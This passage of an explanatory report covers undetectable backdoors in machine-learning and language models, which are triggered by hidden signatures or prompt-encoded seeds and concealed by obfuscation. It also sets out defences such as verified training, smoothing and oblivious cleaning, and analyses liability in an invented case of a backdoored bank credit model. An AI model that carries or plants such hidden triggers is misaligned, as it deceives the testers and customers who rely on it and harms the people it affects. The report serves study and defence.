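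Suppose r is truly random. With 128-bit seeds, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces r. The backdoor then never activates, so the model gives the same outputs as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two models indistinguishable. Now suppose the provider sets r to the generator's output for a secret seed. The backdoor works, but nobody else can tell this r from a random one. A tester therefore can't distinguish the model with the working backdoor from the honest model. Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that people who see triggered inputs can't make new ones.

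In a classifier, the seed and signature go into the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so the provider of a language model needs another way to hide a message in an ordinary prompt. For example, the correct spelling of a chosen word could stand for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, although a 128-bit seed would need 128 such words. When the seed is present, the model switches to a second, malicious language model. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable hiding method exists. The language-model version also doesn't stop people from reusing a trigger they have seen.

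| Backdoor | Models covered | Hidden from | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box testers | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | White-box testers | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer | White-box testers | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any network the provider obfuscates | White-box testers | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
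| Obfuscated language model | Any language model the provider obfuscates | White-box testers | As above, plus a way to hide messages in prompts |

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to later work. A customer can also avoid this attack by insisting on unobfuscated weights in a standard design.

### Remedies that don't depend on detection

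One remedy in the 2022 paper is to verify the training. For the random-feature backdoor, this works only if the verification covers the random numbers. Otherwise, the provider could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still deliver a backdoored model. Proof-of-learning's statistical test of starting weights would not help, because no practical test can tell the doctored numbers from correctly drawn ones. The customer can supply the random numbers or require a proof that the provider drew them correctly. Several servers can also generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest.

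Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that a customer paying for the provider's expertise has no agreed program to check the work against. Verification therefore suits customers that know what training they want and need only the computing power.

The customer can also try to remove a backdoor by training the delivered model a little further. This does not affect the signature backdoor, because ordinary inputs never activate the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to prevent further training from changing a whole network. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Gradients measure the effect of changing one weight at a time, so every gradient is zero and training never changes the weights. A customer who tried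 to fine-tune such a network would notice that nothing happened, whereas a network with the signature backdoor can still be trained except for the backdoor component.

The customer can also smooth the model by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of each input. If the answers lie between −1 and 1 and the noise in each number has standard deviation σ, then for any two inputs

difference between smoothed answers ≤ 3.84 × distance between the inputs ÷ σ

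This holds whatever the trainer did to the model. More noise gives more protection but can make the model less accurate by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L measures how quickly the true answer changes as the inputs change.

The guarantee is weak for models of realistic size. With the settings in the paper's own example, a model with 10,000 inputs and an average error of 0.05 could have an error of 0.15 after smoothing, and an input change of up to about 0.03 could move the answer by at most 0.25. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover switching a single input from 0 to 1, which is a change of 1. By the same formula, covering one such switch would take about 9 billion inputs. These are worst-case figures, and smoothing may do better in practice. However, a trainer who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and can also encode the signature with enough redundancy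 to survive the noise.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Smoothing has another weakness, according to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two of its four authors with the 2022 paper. In the paper's example, a tax agency buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the supplier has secretly whitelisted certain people. The supplier can make the model wrong for every input close to a whitelisted person's return, so averaging over nearby inputs still gives the wrong answer.

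Their own method queries the model at random inputs, which are usually far from the input the customer needs an answer for. The model must be right about most of these random inputs, or it would fail an ordinary accuracy test. If the true answers follow a known kind of rule, the customer can then use the model's answers to work out the one it needs.

Suppose the true answer is a linear function of the inputs, and the customer wants the answer for an input x*.

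1. The customer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*. It chooses them so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs.
2. It asks the model for its answers at both points.
3. It extends the line through those two answers back to x*.
4. It repeats this with other lines and takes the median result.

For example, if the points are 6 and 10 units from x* and the answers are 32 and 40, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 20 at x*. The backdoored model might output 90 at x*, but the customer never uses that answer.

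This needs no labelled data, works through an endpoint, and uses a number of queries that doesn't grow with the number of input variables. However, extending the line magnifies the model's errors. For n input variables, the basic method needs a model 20n times as accurate as the answer the customer wants. With 100 variables, an answer correct to within 1 unit requires a model correct to within 0.0005 units on most inputs. A refined version reduces the growth in error from a factor of roughly n to about n^0.9, if the noise in the true data is harmless. For rules that are polynomials of degree d, the factor is around (nd²)^d, which is about 730 million for degree 3 and 100 variables.

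Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to clean a whole model when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the true rule is simple enough, like a shallow decision tree. The customer queries the model to find out which combinations of inputs matter, then uses its own data to measure how much each one matters. The resulting model is therefore essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. Cleaning an untrusted model is feasible even for some rules that researchers believe would take impractically long to learn from examples alone.

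The security of these methods depends on the true answers, not the model, so a supplier can't defeat them with a cleverer backdoor. But the customer must know that the true rule has the right form, and the proofs assume evenly distributed inputs. Loan defaults, photographs and ordinary language are not known to meet these conditions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

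### When defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the task and tampers with the model, but doesn't choose the trigger, which is a random input. The defender can read the model but has no correctly labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this reverses their set-up, in which the attacker chooses the input but doesn't control the task.

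If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence in this game is exactly as hard as learning the task from examples. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for families of functions rich enough to include obfuscated programs. Neural networks can compute any circuit of logic gates, so if obfuscation exists, the family of all large networks is such a family, and no practical defence can work for every network. A defence might still work for a narrower family, but these results don't show whether the networks that ordinary training produces form one.

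### Testing the model or verifying the run

The choice between testing and verification depends on which attacker the customer fears. Testing can catch backdoors planted with poisoned data, including those that an honest provider picked up by accident. It gives no assurance against a provider that builds in a signature check and gives the customer only query access to the model.

Verification can rule out both the signature backdoor and the random-feature backdoor, but only if the customer specifies the training program, the data and the source of the random numbers. Verification must also cover every step of the training run and the training of any pretrained model the run starts from. If the customer can only query the model through an endpoint, it must cover the model's answers too.

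Verification would not help the bank in the example, which hired Snoogle for its expertise. The bank could round loan amounts before passing them to the model. This would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits, but Snoogle could have hidden it in the address instead.

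## Who carries the risk

A bank downloads an open-weight language model from a model hub and fine-tunes it on a cloud service, using 100,000 past loan applications. The model sorts new applicants into risk bands, which the bank uses to set interest rates. It passes the bank's accuracy test. Two years later, an auditor notices that the model nearly always puts applicants who name one employer in the riskiest band. By then the bank has overcharged 4,000 borrowers by an average of €1,500, or €6 million in total.

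This case is invented, but customers already use every arrangement in it. The borrowers dealt only with the bank, so they will claim against it. The bank's chances of recovering the money from someone else depend on where the backdoor came from, what its contracts allow and what it can prove.

### Finding the responsible party

| Where the backdoor entered | Who could have prevented it | What could have revealed it |
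|---|---|---|
| The published model | The publisher | The publisher's training data and records, and sometimes a scan of the weights |
| The download, after publication | The hub or the publisher | A signed hash from the publisher |
| The fine-tuning run | The cloud company | Repeating or proving parts of the run |
| The loan applications | The bank | Inspecting the examples before training |

Because the auditor has found the trigger, the bank can repeat the fine-tuning on other machines with the same data and test the new model with the trigger. If the new model has the same bias, the cause is probably in the download or the loan files. If it doesn't, the bank will suspect the cloud company, but the test doesn't prove the company is responsible, because a backdoor may appear in one run and not in another.

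A cloud company that did nothing wrong may be unable to prove it. Jin and colleagues note that training services have no way to prove they did the contracted work, especially when they keep the weights. In the system Jin and colleagues built, the company can sign the hashes it sends during training. The bank could produce those signatures in a dispute, and the company could not deny having sent the hashes.

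### Contracts and licences

Cloud contracts usually divide security between the cloud company and the customer, which AWS calls "shared responsibility". The cloud company protects its buildings, hardware and underlying software, while the customer protects its data, its access settings and whatever it chooses to run. The bank would therefore be responsible for its choice of model and for its loan files. Responsibility for a managed fine-tuning job is harder to divide this way, because the cloud company runs training code that the bank can't see.

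The contract will probably also limit what the cloud company pays. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the 12 months before the claim, sometimes counting only the service at fault. Suppose the bank paid €300,000 that year, of which €4,000 was for fine-tuning. The bank could recover at most 5% of its €6 million loss under a cap based on all fees, and less than 0.1% under a cap based on the fine-tuning fees. Many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing, but the two sides could dispute whether one rogue employee's act counts as the company's.

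Indemnities, which are promises to cover claims by outsiders, seldom help in a case like this because AI companies typically offer them for copyright claims, not for financial harm caused by a wrong answer.

The bank can expect even less from the model's publisher. Under the Apache License 2.0 (2004), which many open models use, the publisher supplies the work "AS IS", without warranties, and the user is "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is suitable. The licence excludes the publisher's liability for damages except where the law forbids this, with deliberate and grossly negligent acts given as examples. A publisher that deliberately planted the backdoor might therefore still be liable, if the bank could identify it and prove what it did. The licence also lets anyone who redistributes the work sell a warranty with it, so a bank could pay a company to provide one for an open model.

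European banks have some rights that other customers lack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets minimum terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank is still fully responsible for its own compliance.

A right to audit is of little use if the cloud company kept no checkpoints or record of the data it used. The bank would do better to specify in the contract that the company must keep these records, and for how long.

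### The bank's duties under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. The law firm Arthur Cox lists access to essential services among the areas covered by the Act's Annex III, and that area includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company responsible for the finished system the "provider". Here the provider is the bank, because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. The cloud company and the model's publisher are its suppliers.

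Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the technical measures must address data and model poisoning where appropriate, and must suit the risks and circumstances. The cloud company had permission to change the weights, so it doesn't clearly count as an unauthorised third party, although nobody authorised it to add a backdoor. The requirement also doesn't specify which checks by the bank would be enough.

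The fourth paragraph of Article 25 covers any third party whose models, tools, services or components go into a high-risk system, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. Under the current text, published by the European Commission as *Article 25*, the bank and each supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

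Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the licence is open. The bank would therefore need an agreement with the publisher of its downloaded model. A large AI company may offer standard terms, but an individual who uploaded a modified copy to a hub may not reply to the bank.

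Under the same article, a company that makes someone else's finished AI system high-risk, for example by using a general office assistant to assess loans, becomes the system's provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

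None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems like the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation also made breaches of the supplier duties punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Fines go to public budgets, so they would not compensate the borrowers.

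If the bank started using its model before December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only once it made a significant change to the system's design. This could discourage repairs, because retraining the model to remove a suspected backdoor might bring the system under those rules. That risk depends on what counts as a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still working on guidelines for the related concept of a "substantial modification".

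### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The Act has separate rules for companies that supply general-purpose models, and these already apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a supplier must tell businesses that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limitations, where the training data came from, and how the supplier selected it.

This information would help the bank, but the publisher of an open model may not have to provide it. The publisher is exempt if the licence allows free use and modification, the weights are public, the publisher earns no money from the model, and the model isn't among the most powerful, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The publisher must still release a summary of the training data. The bank would thus need a written agreement with a publisher that the general-purpose rules don't require to document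 the model for it.

Fine-tuning could in principle make the bank a general-purpose model provider too. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the bank can't find out or estimate the original amount, fixed thresholds apply instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

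The bank is nowhere near the limit. Computing power for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. The weights are the same in both runs, so only the tokens matter:

- Original training, for illustration: 15 trillion tokens, a third of which is 5 trillion
- The bank's fine-tuning: 100,000 applications × 500 tokens × 3 epochs = 150 million

The bank would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to pass the threshold. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes and the new data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

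Computing power is a poor guide to security risk. Someone can plant a backdoor by training a model on a few hundred examples, which takes far less than a third of the computing power used for the original training. So a person who fine-tunes a popular model on unchecked data and uploads the result would normally have no duty under these rules to document what changed.

### Product liability in the EU

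The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not they were at fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). It covers software, including AI. People can also claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

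The Directive would be of little use to the bank's borrowers. They have lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. A borrower could claim under it only if the overcharging had caused harm it does cover, such as a medically recognised psychological illness.

The Directive would matter much more for the backdoored road-sign model. If a car misread a stop sign and injured someone, the victim could claim against the car maker or the company that supplied the defective model as a component. Neither could rely on a contractual liability cap, because the Directive forbids manufacturers from limiting their liability to victims. A developer who gave the model away outside any commercial activity would be exempt, but a car maker that built the free model into its car would still be liable, and an "as is" licence would leave it with the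 loss.

Victims also get help proving their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the court can require it in an understandable form. This evidence could include training logs and dataset records. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

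A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that, when it released the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An honest car maker might cite the theorems on undetectable backdoors. But those theorems concern tests of the finished model, and the victim could reply that checks on the training run would have exposed the problem. Finland excludes this defence, while Germany allows it for most products.

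National governments have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. The Directive originally said after 9 December, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed the date. With less than four months left, the firm counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. Seven had taken only early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company and may have to rely on the older national law until the country adopts the new rules.

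Claims for financial losses like the borrowers' would mainly rest on contract, consumer credit and data protection law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm caused by AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The same case in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so the bank's borrowers would rely on banking, contract and consumer law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. A bank with a backdoored model could unknowingly give false reasons, since the software would list income or debt as the cause when it was really the trigger. If the employer in the case mostly hired people of one ethnic group, the bank could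 also face a discrimination claim.

Using an outside supplier wouldn't transfer these duties to the supplier. In June 2023, the three main federal banking regulators told banks that relying on third parties does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and lawfully.

The bank would struggle to recover its loss from the suppliers. In most states, commercial law lets a seller exclude implied warranties by selling something "as is", and businesses can usually agree to cap damages. Many states also bar product liability claims for purely financial loss. People with physical injuries have a better chance, though courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

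### Official guidance and actual checks

Official guidance lists precautions for the bank, but following them gives it no legal protection. NIST, the US standards institute, classifies poisoning and supply-chain attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) and warns that the known defences have limits.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes and using digital signatures. It also advises customers to consider asking model suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" limits the certificate's value, because an honest supplier could sign it while unaware of poisoned documents in its data. The certificate would still help the customer show that it had asked about the data,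 and a false one could support a claim against the supplier.

Studies of what companies do are small, and some are old. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face Deep Learning Model Registry* (Jiang et al., 2023) interviewed 12 practitioners. It found that users valued information about a model's origin but often couldn't get it, and that a model's published performance didn't always match what users measured. These samples are too small to establish how many companies check a model's hash or signature before using it.

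### Insurance

Insurance could cover part of the bank's loss, but the bank would have to work out which policy applied. Cyber insurance typically covers intrusions and data breaches, and an insurer could argue that nobody broke into the bank's systems. Professional liability insurance covers customers' claims over faulty services, which is closer to what happened, but it may exclude refunds of money the bank should never have charged.

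Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology policies in light of the new Directive, and to look closely at exclusions and any promises to indemnify business partners.

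### Liability for the party best able to verify

Some lawyers and economists argue that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The cloud company is in that position when a backdoor is added during fine-tuning, because only it can record the run as it happens. Making the company liable would also give it a reason to offer records that customers can't create themselves.

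Liability caps weaken that incentive. Suppose a reliable check would add €2,000 to the cost of the bank's job. If the cloud company had to pay the whole €6 million loss, checking would save it money whenever the chance of a backdoor was above 1 in 3,000. With liability capped at €300,000, the chance would have to be above 1 in 150, and with a cap of €4,000, above 1 in 2. These figures leave out the damage to the company's reputation, which might persuade a large company to check anyway.

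The main objection to full liability is that the cloud company doesn't know what is at stake in each job. It charges the same €4,000 to a bank and to someone building a joke generator. If 1 job in 10,000 caused a €6 million loss, full liability would add €600, or 15%, to the average price, and customers with harmless uses would pay most of it. A single claim might also bankrupt a small training company, and the bank would then recover little.

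The bank can also detect some things the cloud company can't, because it has the repayment records. These would eventually show that borrowers from the named employer repaid more reliably than their risk band predicted. Regularly comparing predictions with repayments might have revealed the problem well before the auditor did. The cloud company also has no special ability to judge whether the bank's loan files or the downloaded model were clean.

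These objections are persuasive for the data and the base model but much weaker for the training run. A sensible contract would make the cloud company liable for departures from the agreed run. It would cap that liability, and both the cap and the price would reflect the bank's declared use. The bank would remain responsible for its data, its choice of model and its monitoring. The AI Act will leave the bank responsible to regulators and require its suppliers to help, but it doesn't determine how the bank and its suppliers share the cost of a failure.

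### Researchers' attackers and real ones

How much a bank should spend on these precautions depends partly on whether the attacks in research papers resemble real ones. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. It concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they usually do in practice. The malicious uploads found on Hugging Face relied on scripts and templates rather than learned backdoors, which is further reason to doubt that the attacks in papers are realistic.

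The same survey found that all six kinds of attack were possible against systems that companies use. The criticism also applies less to outsourced training than to other settings, because the cloud company does hold the data, code and weights, which is what researchers assume.

Experiments can also assume an attacker with more or less access than the one a particular customer faces. Li and colleagues found that most attacks on fine-tuning assume that the attacker can add training examples but can't change the weights. This fits someone who submits false loan applications, but it understates what the cloud company could do, and the model's publisher doesn't need access to the bank's data. Li and colleagues warn that results based on different assumptions may not be comparable, so a low success rate for one kind of attacker doesn't mean that the bank is safe from another.

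The lack of confirmed cases is hard to interpret, because few companies would recognise a learned backdoor if they had one. In the bank's case, the bias in the credit model would look like an ordinary modelling error until someone noticed the employer's name. Even then, the bank might correct the interest rates without finding out that the bias was deliberate.
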